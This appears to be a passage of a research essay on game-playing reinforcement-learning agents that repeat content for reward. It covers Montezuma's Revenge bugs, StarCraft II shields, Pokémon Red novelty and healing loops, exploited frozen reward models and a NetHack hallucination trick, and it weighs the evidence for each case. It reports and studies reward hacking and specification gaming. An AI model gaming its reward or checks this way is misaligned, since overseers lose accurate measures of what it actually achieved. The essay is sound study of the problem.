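In Road Runner and Alien, agents went back for the same points partly because they were bad at the rest of the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to be fairly good before it can repeat anything that earns points, and researchers found the loops only after they had built programs that could get through most of a level.

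### Why the game became a test of exploration

The 24 rooms of the first level form a triangle. The player starts at the top and has to reach a room in the bottom left corner, with locked doors in the way. Lintunen and Machado (2026) explain in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that the player needs three of the level's four keys, must save two of them until the third-to-last room, and has to visit at least 15 rooms. Gems and enemies along the way give extra points.

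The last room is the treasure room, where the player can collect gems for a while before the next level begins. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) say that every level after the third is nearly identical to the third, so they treat finishing level three as finishing the game.

The first reward is the key in the starting room, where the creature to dodge is a rolling skull. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of reaching the key at random as a product:

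p(key) = p(first ladder) × p(rope) × p(second ladder) × p(skull) × p(third ladder)

If an agent had a one in ten chance of getting through each stage, it would get through all five once in 100,000 tries. In practice, random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps, which is why researchers adopted the game as a test of exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues report that by 2019, agents without a special incentive to explore had scored at most 2,500 points and never finished level one. Some had trained on as many as 22 billion frames, more than eleven years of play.

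### The treasure room

Ecoffet and colleagues' program Go-Explore searches the game before any neural network learns to play it. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led to each. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the emulator to that moment, takes up to 100 random actions, and adds any new situations to the archive. Two screens count as the same situation if they look alike when shrunk to 11 by 8 grey blocks. If the search reaches a known situation with a higher score than before, the new route replaces the old one. In a second stage, a neural network learns to match the best routes reliably.

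The researchers ran the search 100 times. After 1.2 billion frames, 57 runs had finished level one, and in 51 of them the highest-scoring route used a bug known as the treasure room curse. A particular sequence of actions in the treasure room stops the game from moving the player to the next level. Gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing, and the player can collect them indefinitely. Players had found this bug first, as they had the Q*bert tricks, and Ecoffet and colleagues cite the Atari Compendium's list for it.

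The gems are worth a lot compared with the rest of the game. The routes that the researchers later used to teach agents the first three levels scored between 35,200 and 51,900 points in total, which a player in the treasure room could match by collecting 36 to 52 gems.

The bug meets the first and third conditions for repetition, since the points keep coming from one room and the designers meant that room to lead to the next level. The second condition, that a path forward is available, is harder to judge because the bug makes it impossible to leave the treasure room, whereas a player in Q*bert could leave the blinking pyramid. But if the player hadn't triggered the bug, they would have moved on without doing anything special, so the path was available until then.

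The figure of 51 out of 57 counts the successful searches whose best route used the bug, and no trained agent was involved. A search that keeps whatever scores highest needs to find the right sequence by chance only once. The archive probably made the search more likely to exploit the bug. Each new gem gave a known situation a higher score, so the search stored it as an improvement and reset one of the counts that made it less likely to pick that situation again.

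Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before the second stage, so the bug did not inflate their trained agents' average score of 43,763 points. Their average for the search itself, 57,439, probably includes points gained through the bug.

They also ran a version of the search that was given the player's position, room, level and keys. It strongly favored situations on the furthest level reached, giving those one level behind a tenth of the weight and those two levels behind a hundredth. All 50 runs finished at least seven levels, with an average score of 148,220, and none of the highest-scoring routes used the bug. The level information evidently helped the search avoid the treasure room, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the room and key information would have improved exploration anyway.

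It is not clear that a very strong agent would score more by exploiting the bug than by finishing levels. One agent trained from these routes played for 28.7 hours with no time limit, finished 1,441 levels and scored 18,003,200 points, or about 12,500 points every 72 seconds. To match that rate, an agent stuck in the treasure room would have to collect a gem roughly every six seconds, and Ecoffet and colleagues don't say how quickly the gems appear.

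Although that agent played practically the same level more than 1,400 times, it fails the second condition because it took the path forward every time and the game had no other content. Its score shows that it could survive for a very long time, but not that it had 1,441 levels' worth of different skills.

### The middle room

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, describe a second bug, which they say nobody had documented before. It occurs in each level's middle room, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. If a player carrying a key jumps left from the rope on the right-hand side and touches the platform where the skull patrols, the key disappears and the player earns points. Players normally use up a key by opening a door.

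This becomes a loop because the key in the first room reappears after a while. The player can fetch it, carry it to the middle room, jump from the rope, and return for the next one. Picking up the key also earns points, so the player scores twice on each lap.

The exploit needs both the returning key and the bug. If keys never came back, level one would allow at most four such jumps, and each would use up a key that the player might need for a door. Without the bug, the player would still get some points each time the key returned, but would soon have little reason to carry it anywhere except to a locked door.

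Mhammedi and Cohan found the bug with a search program called GowU. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups, each copy taking random actions. The winner in each group is the surviving copy with the highest score, with ties going to the copy on the least familiar screen. Copies that die restart from the current winner's position in their group. At intervals, the whole group moves to its winner's position, and any group whose best score is below the overall best moves to the overall winner's position.

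Such a program is very vulnerable to this loop because it uses familiarity only to break ties. A copy that has just earned points in the middle room outranks one that has explored five new rooms without scoring, and the other copies then move to the scoring copy's position. The researchers prevented this by treating the jump as a death during the search. They don't report how many searches had fallen into the loop or how many points it produced.

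The middle room meets all three conditions. The points come from the same two rooms, the key can still open the locked doors, and the designers clearly meant the player to open them. Earlier teams didn't know about the bug, so they couldn't have screened their results for it. Some older scores may include points from it, though there is no evidence that they do.

### Waiting for the key

The returning key had appeared eight years earlier, in work by Salimans and Chen. They recorded a person scoring 71,500 in Montezuma's Revenge with a tool that let the player rewind mistakes. They then trained an agent by starting it near the end of that recording. Once at least a fifth of its attempts did as well as the recording from that point, they moved the starting point a little earlier, and they repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning.

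The agent scored 74,500, partly by collecting more diamonds. Once enough time had passed for a key to reappear, the agent also used it to take a route that was not in the recording. This happens at 4:25 in the researchers' video, which runs at double speed, so it was nearly nine minutes into the game.

People disagree about what the agent exploited. Some lists of specification gaming examples describe it as a flaw in the emulator, but Salimans and Chen call it a feature of the game that was "unknown to us", and Mhammedi and Cohan call it "a feature of the game, not a bug".

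The difference matters because a flaw in the emulator would not exist on a real console, and an agent that relied on one would not really be playing Montezuma's Revenge. Mhammedi and Cohan have the better argument. They point out that some levels require the first room's key more than once, so a player sometimes has to wait for it. The game could hardly work that way unless the designers had intended the key to return.

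Some of their own highest-scoring agents often go back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears, instead of travelling to distant rooms for keys. This sometimes lets them finish a level faster.

The agent paces between two rooms and picks up the same key over and over, earning points each time, so it meets the first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because it then takes the path forward, carrying the keys to doors and finishing the level. If it instead took the same key to the middle room and jumped from the rope, it would be repeating content for points. The waiting looks identical in both cases, so anyone watching a short clip would probably take the first for repetition too.

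The designers may well have wanted players to explore the distant rooms, at least on levels where the extra keys are optional. If so, waiting for the key to return would be a shortcut, which skips content rather than repeating it, and a person who knew that the key returns might reasonably do the same.

A count of the levels these agents finished would strengthen the evidence that they progressed faster. Mhammedi and Cohan give only scores for the trained agents, the best being 263,111. At 12,500 points per level, the rate in Go-Explore's longest game, that would be about 21 levels. But the rule against the middle-room jump applied only during the search, and the agents then trained on the ordinary score, which still rewarded the jump. They probably never found it, since the routes they learned from did not include it, but it cannot be ruled out from the scores alone.

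### Stuck on the last life

The software around the game can also keep an agent on one level. A defect in the Arcade Learning Environment reportedly stops a player on the last life from advancing to the next level. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) had to work around this defect when they trained a version of Go-Explore that played its way back to earlier situations instead of restoring them.

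This would particularly affect agents that give up lives on purpose. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who dies reappears where they entered the room. The 2019 *Go-Explore* paper calls losing a life "a strict waste of time" for this reason, and dying does not bring back points as it does in Road Runner. But dying could save time for an agent that has crossed a room to fetch something and needs to go back the way it came.

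An agent with this habit might reach the treasure room on its last life and be unable to leave. To an observer, this would look much like the treasure room curse, since the agent reaches the end of the level and never moves on. But it would not count as repetition, because the software has no path forward. The agent's earlier deaths would have caused the problem, but it could not have learned this from the rules of the game.

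Ecoffet and colleagues dealt with the defect by ending each episode at the first death, so the agent never trains on its last life. This may have a drawback, since Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues had reported that ending episodes at each death was harmful in this game.

### How well agents play in 2026

Current scores range from almost nothing to well above the human world record, depending mainly on how much help the program gets during training. The highest scores come from programs that can restore the emulator to an earlier moment, such as Go-Explore and GowU. The table gives average scores, except for the world record.

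| Player | Help during training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, an extended version of DQN | None | 40 |
| DreamerV3, which also learns from imagined play | None | 1,829 |
| Wayfarer, by Lintunen and Machado | None | 4,187 |
| Human reference score | – | 4,753 |
| MEME | None | 9,429 |
| Human expert | – | 34,900 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | Restores earlier moments | 43,791 |
| GowU, by Mhammedi and Cohan | Restores earlier moments | 196,312 |
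| Human world record | – | 1,219,200 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | Restores earlier moments; knows level, room, position and keys | 1,731,645 |

These scores come from different test conditions, so small differences mean little. Wayfarer's games could last 30 minutes, for example, while Go-Explore's could last almost two hours. Even that limit lowered Go-Explore's scores. Without it, one of the 2021 agents frequently passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of play.

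Wayfarer, from October 2026, is among the best agents that learn from a single continuous stream of play. It learns longer manoeuvres, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder, and can choose each one as a single decision. Over five runs, its mean score was below the human reference score, but its median, 5,108, was above it. The human reference is itself low, about a seventh of an expert's score.

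An agent that scores around 5,000 points has most likely not finished level one, so the treasure room cannot explain its score. The middle room might explain it, because an agent that cannot finish the level could still reach that loop by opening the first door and waiting for the key to return. As ordinary agents improve, the middle room is therefore probably the first of these bugs they will run into.

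## Repetition caused by rewards that researchers added: StarCraft II, Pokémon Red and learned rewards

The agents described so far repeated whatever earned points under the game's own scoring rules. But some games keep no score, and others reward the player too rarely for an agent to learn. In these games, researchers often add shaping rewards, extra rewards for things that usually go with progress, such as damaging an enemy or reaching an unfamiliar place. Agents have found ways to earn these rewards repeatedly too.

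### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a 2010 strategy game in which players build and command armies. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark, uses only small battles from the game. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced an improved version of the benchmark, explains that each agent controls a single unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The agents have to learn to work together, for example by all attacking one enemy until it dies and then moving on to the next.

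The benchmark's designers rewarded agents for damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. But units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that regenerate. In an account that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, said the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let the shields recover, and then damaged the units again.

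Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and the agents earn a reward of 1 for each point of damage. Killing it immediately earns 150. If they instead remove only its shield and wait for the shield to recover, they earn 50 per round. After three rounds they have earned 150, and they can still kill the enemy for another 150. A bonus for winning wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the agents could still collect it at the end of a long battle.

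Only the shield half of the reward was faulty. Protoss hit points don't regenerate, so agents could be rewarded for each one only once. The same would have been true of the targets in CoastRunners if they had not reappeared.

Samvelyan's account is first-hand, but it appeared seven years after the benchmark and includes no figures. Samvelyan doesn't say which learning algorithm the team used or how many training runs ended this way.

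The team also ran early experiments without any shaping reward. According to Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, the reward rose as hoped, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, at which point the built-in AI took over and fought quite well. This isn't repetition, but it suggests that the agents would have learned a shortcut under either reward.

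### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player explores a large map, catches creatures, and trains them to defeat a series of gym leaders. It has no running score, so anyone who wants to train an agent on it has to write a reward. Peter Whidden, whose 2023 video about his agent drew more than 7.5 million views, began with a reward for novelty. His account, which Dharna and colleagues also published, describes a procedure that runs at every step:

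1. Shrink the current screen to a smaller image.
2. Find the most similar images among those already stored.
3. If any of them differs from the current one by less than a set threshold, treat the screen as familiar and give no reward.
4. Otherwise, give a reward and store the new image.

This worked well at first. The agent quickly left the room where the game begins and went outdoors. It then stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers are animated and other characters walk around.

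An agent can earn many rewards in one place, even though the procedure should never reward the same image twice, because moving elements can combine into many different images. A flower animation alone would soon run out of new ones. But suppose that the water and the flowers each have four phases of animation, and that two characters can each stand on any of ten tiles. An agent that stands still could then see 4 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 different screens, and each would earn a reward if they all differed by more than the threshold. These numbers are invented, but Whidden also blames the combination of moving elements.

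A screen showing a new town earned the same reward as one in which a character had moved one tile to the left, and the agent could get the latter much more easily. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent began to explore. By the time GamesRadar published *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent could defeat the first gym leader but couldn't find its way through the cave that follows.

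The threshold is hard to choose in principle. Moving water counts as a discovery if the threshold is too low, while a new cave that looks much like the last one counts as familiar if it is too high. Go-Explore's designers faced a similar choice when they decided how much to shrink the screen images from Montezuma's Revenge.

Researchers call the general difficulty the noisy-TV problem. An agent that earns reward for unfamiliar sights has a reason to keep exploring a maze, because the corridors become familiar after a few visits and stop earning reward. But if one room contains a television showing random static, the agent earns the most reward by staying in front of it, because the static never becomes familiar.

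Dharna and colleagues attribute the flower-watching to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that sees raw pixels. They suggest that an agent that perceived only that flowers were present, and not their exact shape and colour, would not have got stuck watching them, though it might find some other source of randomness. However, what the reward compares matters more than what the agent sees. If Whidden had kept the same reward and given the agent a better description of the town, standing by the water would have earned just as much.

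### Healing for reward

Whidden later joined a larger team that avoided the animation problem altogether. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for each new map position they visited, and a moving flower doesn't change the player's position. Without this reward, their agents hardly left the starting town. They also rewarded story events, higher levels and healing:

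| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Visits a new map position | 0.005 |
| Completes an event, such as an important battle or a step in a quest | 2 |
| Raises the total level of its team by one | 0.5, falling to 0.125 above a total of 22 |
| Restores one Pokémon from no health to full health | 2.5 |

A player can raise levels almost indefinitely by fighting weak wild Pokémon, so the researchers cut the reward for levels to a quarter once the team was strong enough for the second gym. They put no such limit on healing. The healing reward also counted only gains in health, so an agent lost no reward when its Pokémon got hurt, and it received 1.25 each time a Pokémon lost half its health and regained it. A theorem from 1999 describes shaping rewards that can't produce a net gain when an agent leaves a state and returns to it.

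The agents found this loophole most reliably when they started the game with Bulbasaur. This Pokémon can learn Leech Seed, a move that drains health from the opponent and gives it to Bulbasaur. The agents used it against wild Zubats, which also have a draining move. Each side kept taking health back from the other, so the battles were almost endless and Bulbasaur kept healing. Just before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent would visit a Poké Center to heal the whole team and earn the reward again.

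Pleines and colleagues trained five agents in each setup and compared them with 30 games by skilled human players. The averages per game were:

| Player | Heals | Poké Center visits | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents starting with Squirtle | 13 | 19 | 85% |
| Agents starting with Bulbasaur | 399 | 88 | 0% |
| Agents starting with Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 9 | 0 | 26% |
| Humans | 23 | 13 | 100% |

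This is some of the best evidence for any case of repetition, because the researchers counted the repeated behaviour, measured progress separately, and removed the suspected cause. Without the healing reward, about a quarter of the Bulbasaur games reached Cerulean City, so the reward had been hindering those agents. Agents with Squirtle did far better, so the reward was not the only problem. The researchers point out that Bulbasaur learns a useful attack relatively late.

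The healing reward also did some good. When the researchers removed it from the Squirtle agents, about as many games reached Cerulean City (91 percent), but the share that defeated the gym leader there fell from 27 to 7 percent. The results varied a lot between runs, so this drop could partly be chance. But the agents had also stopped using Poké Centers. A player whose whole team faints returns to the last Poké Center visited, so agents that hadn't used one had to walk back from the starting town.

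In three other setups, at least one run in five found a simpler loop, in which the agent fought wild Pokémon near the starting town and went back to the player's mother, who heals the team. The Squirtle agents mostly avoided such loops, so testing the reward only with Squirtle might have made it seem safe.

### Pacing between two tiles

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents only on the opening of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle. In their early experiments, agents earned small rewards for movement and learned to pace back and forth between two tiles.

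They also found that agents pressed the A button or did nothing most of the time. This looks just as repetitive, but nothing suggests that the reward encouraged it, so it is better described as a failure to learn.

The researchers counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times, or if a detector found repetitive button presses more than twenty times. By this measure, 41.2 percent of 1,000 episodes were loops, and penalties for repetition reduced this to 4.7 percent. The penalties were based on much the same counts of visits and button patterns, so the drop shows only that the agents learned to avoid what was being counted. They may also have made more progress, but Mudireddy and Patibandla don't report how often agents trained without the penalties completed each task.

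An earlier project had got much further. The final page of its write-up, *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, describes an agent that beats the whole game, although scripts still handle some parts. The page also describes exploration rewards as "super powerful, but hard to tune".

### How a reward model learns from short clips

In all these cases, someone wrote a reward formula and overlooked something. Researchers can instead have people judge what the agent does and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work for Atari games. The agent never sees the score and trains only on the reward model's output.

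A person watches two clips of the agent playing, each between one and two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call it a tie or say that the clips can't be compared. The reward model gives a number to each moment of play, and adding up these numbers gives a total for each clip, R_A and R_B. The model's predicted probability that the person prefers clip A is:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

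If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the predicted probability is 73 percent. If the person prefers clip B, training adjusts the network so that B's total rises relative to A's. After thousands of comparisons, the network should give higher totals to better play. The agent can then train on the network's rewards at every step, even though people have seen only a tiny part of the agent's experience.

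Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined this method with recordings of expert play. They used up to 6,800 comparisons between two clips, each lasting 25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The clips covered at most 340,000 of 50 million steps, less than one percent. In most of their experiments, a program always chose the clip that earned more points in the game, so the researchers could check the reward model against the true score.

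### Almost shooting the spider

Normally, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. Ibarz and colleagues also took the finished reward model from a successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than those whose reward models had kept learning. As training went on, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual game score collapsed.

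The paper shows that agents in these three games exploited the reward model, but it doesn't describe what they did. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such cases, quotes short descriptions next to links to the researchers' videos. In Hero, the model rewarded shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it rewarded a move towards the key before the agent had taken it. In Private Eye, a detective game, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't.

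These descriptions don't mention repetition. Another list, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, reports that the agents repeatedly shot and missed, moved towards the key without grabbing it, and looked left and right. This is weaker evidence than the paper itself, but it fits well with the paper's results, because an agent could hardly have raised its predicted reward so far by missing a spider once.

The use of short clips probably explains much of this. Suppose a clip shows the agent walking up to the key and taking it. The reward model has to give that clip a high total reward, but it can place the reward either on the moment when the agent takes the key or on the steps just before. The difference hardly matters in normal play, because an agent that gets so close usually takes the key. But if the reward falls on the earlier steps, a new agent trained on this model can earn it any number of times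 by approaching the key, turning away and approaching again. Ibarz and colleagues likewise report that badly timed rewards made the model exploitable in some games.

The judge was most likely the program in these cases, because the researchers froze the model from their best run, and only one of the runs they could choose from used human judges. If so, the error came from the model, which had learned the game's own score slightly wrong, and not from anyone misjudging what counted as good play. The agent then found situations where this error raised its reward.

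Freezing the reward model matters because the agent's behaviour changes during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that learned models usually predict well only on inputs similar to their training data. An agent that keeps nearly grabbing a key produces scenes that were probably rare in the original clips. A person who is still comparing clips can mark this behaviour as bad once it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen models.

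Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless identical volleys. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many losses and very few wins. This is a less certain example of repetition. It counts if the model rewarded each hit, but if the agent was only avoiding a loss, its behavior was closer to that of the program that paused Tetris.

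### When people reward the wrong thing

Human judges caused another kind of repetition, even while the reward model was still learning. The people who compared clips for Ibarz and colleagues often tried to help the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

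In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could therefore sometimes gain by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit. This resembles the deliberate deaths in Road Runner, except that here the judges' preferences made the loss worthwhile.

A penalty can also be too small. The researchers hid the end of each game from their agents and, when the program did the judging, replaced it with a penalty. In Seaquest, the agents never learned to surface for oxygen, because the extra time they could spend shooting enemies was worth more than the penalty.

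### Changing the reward

Researchers who use a game's own score have to accept its loopholes if they want to compare their results with other people's, but those who write the reward themselves can change it. Whidden only had to raise a threshold, and the StarCraft team could patch its reward once somebody had watched the agents play. A learned reward is harder to correct because it has no line of code that rewards the agent for nearly reaching the key. The researchers can only supply more comparisons and check that the behaviour goes away.

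The drawback of an added reward is that it has had much less testing than the game's own scoring. Dharna and colleagues point out that the makers of many games refine their scoring and other feedback over years. Those makers test their games on people, though, and that didn't prevent the loop in CoastRunners. A shaping reward may have had no testing before the first agent trains on it, so its problems often first appear in an agent's behaviour. Pleines and colleagues had guarded against one kind of repetition but missed another, and they warn that refining the reward further could create new loopholes.

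## Checking a reported case, and how common such cases are

Many people have retold these cases, usually without the details a reader needs to judge them, such as how many agents behaved this way. Some retellings also contain mistakes. Six steps catch most of the problems:

1. Find the first account, preferably by someone who ran the experiment. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, an article from 2018, describes the program that paused Tetris as learning from high scores. Murphy's own paper explains that it tracked the console's memory, not just the score.
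2. Identify the game, version and platform, because the rules may differ between them. Someone who takes CoastRunners for an Atari game, as several accounts do, would look up the wrong episode cap.
3. Separate what the researchers measured from what they saw on video. An average score covers many games, whereas a video usually shows one, and people tend to share the strangest.
4. Ask how many separately trained agents did it. Thirty test games by the same agent still amount to one agent. If one agent in three did it, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval).
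5. Ask whether the designers wanted something else. The manual may help, and so may the levels themselves, as with the returning key in Montezuma's Revenge.
6. Look for later corrections, including from players. Kotaku repeated the Freiburg researchers' explanation of how their Q*bert agent kept its lives, which players dispute.

Measurements can also be misleading if nobody watches the games. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Martin Klissarov and others trained to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of NetHack. It succeeded in 40 percent of games, which no earlier method had managed. The researchers looked at those games and found that the agent had stayed on the first level, hunting for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing appearance. Sooner or later a monster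 next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software counted this as a success.

Here is what the six steps turn up for the cases so far:

| Case | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Average score and a video | Number of runs unknown |
| NetHack, camping | Organisers' record of levels visited | People probably wrote the rule to stay |
| Kangaroo | Level completion under two rewards | Points and difficulty both fit |
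| Road Runner | Description by people who had trained agents on the game | No counts of deaths or replays |
| Q*bert, luring Coily | Researchers' description | Number of runs unknown, explanation disputed |
| Q*bert, blinking pyramid | Test scores, and players who reproduced the bug | Probably one trained agent |
| Alien | Researchers' description | Number of runs unknown |
| Montezuma's Revenge, treasure room | Count over 100 searches | No trained agent involved |
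| Montezuma's Revenge, middle room | Description of the bug | No count of searches that used it |
| Montezuma's Revenge, returning key | Video | Designers probably intended it |
| StarCraft II | First-hand recollection | Seven years old, no figures |
| Pokémon Red, flowers | First-hand recollection, and a fix that worked | Number of runs unknown |
| Pokémon Red, healing | Counts of heals and progress, with and without the reward | Five agents in each setup |
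| Pokémon Red, pacing | Count over 1,000 episodes | Includes agents that had simply failed to learn |
| Frozen reward models | Predicted reward compared with true score | Repetition known only from descriptions of videos |

Kangaroo and the healing reward come out best. CoastRunners is far better known than either, but the evidence for it is thinner.

### The 2016 table of Atari games

The closest thing to a survey is an appendix table by Bellemare and colleagues. They called a game easy to explore if an agent can find a high-scoring policy by mostly following its current policy and occasionally acting at random. They then divided the easy games by whether such an agent finds a score exploit, and the hard games by how often rewards occur.

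*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) reprints the table, which covers 53 games. Eight of them have a score exploit: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up 'n Down. Another 28 are easy to explore and have no score exploit, and 17 are hard to explore. The eight are 15 percent of all the games and 22 percent of the 36 that are easy to explore.

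I would treat these figures as rough, because the experiments didn't use the distinction and Bellemare and colleagues don't explain how they judged each game. Some of the labels also fit poorly with their own results. They call the 28 easy games without an exploit "human-optimal", but these include Asteroids, Double Dunk, Ice Hockey and Skiing, where DQN failed to score 50 percent better than random play.

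The reprint also changes the definition of a score exploit, which no longer has to miss the game's stated objective. An agent only has to reach a superhuman score, without necessarily playing as a human would. That could include an agent that found a better way to win, and it would exclude any exploit that scores poorly. Seaquest doesn't seem to meet the newer definition, because the 2016 agents averaged at most 3,035 points there, far below the human player in Hester and colleagues' study.

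The count of eight is probably too low, because Bellemare and colleagues looked for exploits only among the easy games. Researchers have since found ways to score by repetition in Q*bert, Alien and Montezuma's Revenge, three of the 17 hard games. Adding these raises the count to 11 of 53, or 21 percent. The table also omits five games for which the same paper reports scores, including Tennis, where an agent can benefit from stalling.

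### Three collections of stories

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 by merging several existing lists. It began with 30 examples and had roughly doubled by 2020. Anyone can submit an example through a form, and Krakovna decides whether it belongs. Kotaku quotes the rule that entries should be "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

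This rule excludes agents that merely play badly. But it sets no standard for the strength of the evidence, so behaviour seen in a single run can qualify. It also leaves some room for judgement, since one could call the low-scoring loop in Alien either a hack or a poor solution.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected stories about programs that evolve by variation and selection, as the Freiburg agents did. They sent a call to mailing lists in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the stories are firsthand.

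The 32 cases in the collection fall into four groups: badly specified objectives, programs that exposed bugs, results that exceeded expectations, and results that resembled something in nature. Not all of them involve gaming an objective, so citing the collection as 32 cases of specification gaming would overcount them.

Dharna and colleagues published the newest collection in August 2026. It contains 26 anecdotes, of which they count 16 as newly documented and 10 as already public. Part of the story had appeared before in three of the 16. They advertised for anecdotes on social media and through their own networks, and approached researchers who they thought had a suitable story. Some of these researchers had told them one over drinks at a conference. They mostly left out tests designed to see whether a system would misbehave, because they wanted surprises that came up during other work.

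Only three of the 26 anecdotes involve repetition in a video game: the boat in CoastRunners, the shields in StarCraft II and the flowers in Pokémon Red. The NetHack camping appears in an introductory passage and isn't one of the 26. Some of the other anecdotes describe successes, such as an unexpected move in the board game Go or a new design for a quantum optics experiment.

These collections overlap in both authors and cases, so a case that appears in three of them may still rest on one experiment. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to compile both the 2018 and 2026 collections, and Krakovna is an author of the 2026 one. Two of the three Freiburg researchers co-authored the 2018 collection, so one of its 32 stories is presumably theirs, and Krakovna's list also includes the Q*bert agents.

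### Why the lists give no rate

None of these collections shows how often agents repeat content, because people don't submit stories about agents that progress as intended. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases that had surprised their creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave an example to show how surprising a story should be. They conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", which may well be true, but they can't establish it from 26 stories chosen for being surprising.

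The size of a list depends on several unknown quantities:

cases on the list = experiments × share with a loop × share of loops that people notice and report

The same list of cases can fit very different rates of looping, depending on what share of loops people report. Suppose a list has 60 cases and researchers have run 10,000 experiments of the relevant kind (an invented number). If people report every loop, 0.6 percent of the experiments had one. If they report one loop in ten, 6 percent did, and if they report one in a hundred, 60 percent did.

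Many loops probably go unreported. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat such results as obstacles, so they fix the bug, change the experiment and move on. A surprise that happened once is only one data point among many. Surprise is also subjective, which makes it awkward to include in a scientific paper. A researcher who looks only at the score may never notice the loop.

The rate also depends on the agent. In Kangaroo, one of the eight games with a score exploit, DQN averaged 4,170 points after 200 million frames. A3C averaged 47 under the same conditions, and 5,476 with a bonus for unfamiliar screens. Without the bonus, A3C scored too little to have been exploiting much. Earlier algorithms tried on the Oracle task had also not found the hallucination trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent found it because it explored more effectively. A rate from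 older agents might therefore be too low for better ones, although a better agent may also find that playing properly earns more.

### Figures with a denominator

A few results do report both how often something happened and how often it could have happened:

| Figure | What it can support |
|---|---|
| 8 of 53 Atari games have an easily found score exploit | A rough idea of how many games are vulnerable, but not how many agents exploit them |
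| In 51 of 57 searches that finished level one of Montezuma's Revenge, the best route used the treasure room bug | A search that keeps the highest score finds this bug easily |
| One Q*bert agent reached the blinking pyramid in 8 of 30 test games | That agent was unreliable |
| 2 of the top 3 neural entries in the NetHack contest appear to have camped | Camping was compatible with a high rank, but the other entries may have differed |
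| At least 1 agent in 5 found a healing loop near the starting town in three Pokémon Red setups | The loop wasn't a single accident |
| 41.2 percent of 1,000 Pokémon Red episodes met a definition of looping | Loops were common in that setup, whatever caused them |
| 3 of 9 frozen reward models led to much worse play | Exploitation of frozen models isn't confined to one game |

These figures can't be averaged because they are counts of different things: games, searches, test games, contest entries, agents, episodes and reward models. Most also come from experiments that people wrote about partly because something went wrong.

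The table of Atari games is the best evidence we have of how common such cases are, since Bellemare and colleagues classified nearly every game they tested and didn't pick out the strange ones. Based on the table, my best guess is that around a fifth of these games have a score exploit that some agent can find. It is unknown how many agents would find each exploit, or how many of the exploits involve repetition.

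To estimate how often agents repeat content, researchers would have to choose the games in advance, train many agents on each, and report all the results, including those from agents that played normally. This would take far more runs than most papers include. If three agents all play normally, the true rate of repetition could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent at the same confidence would take 59 agents, all playing normally.

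## Working out when repetition pays more than progress

A short calculation can often show whether a loop in a particular game will earn an agent more than progress would, which counting past cases can't do. The calculation uses the points each option gives, the time each takes, and how heavily training weights later rewards.

### A loop against a single prize

Suppose a loop pays r points every k steps, with the first payment after k steps. Discounting multiplies that payment by γᵏ, the next by γ²ᵏ, and so on, which gives a geometric series:

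loop = rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + … = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

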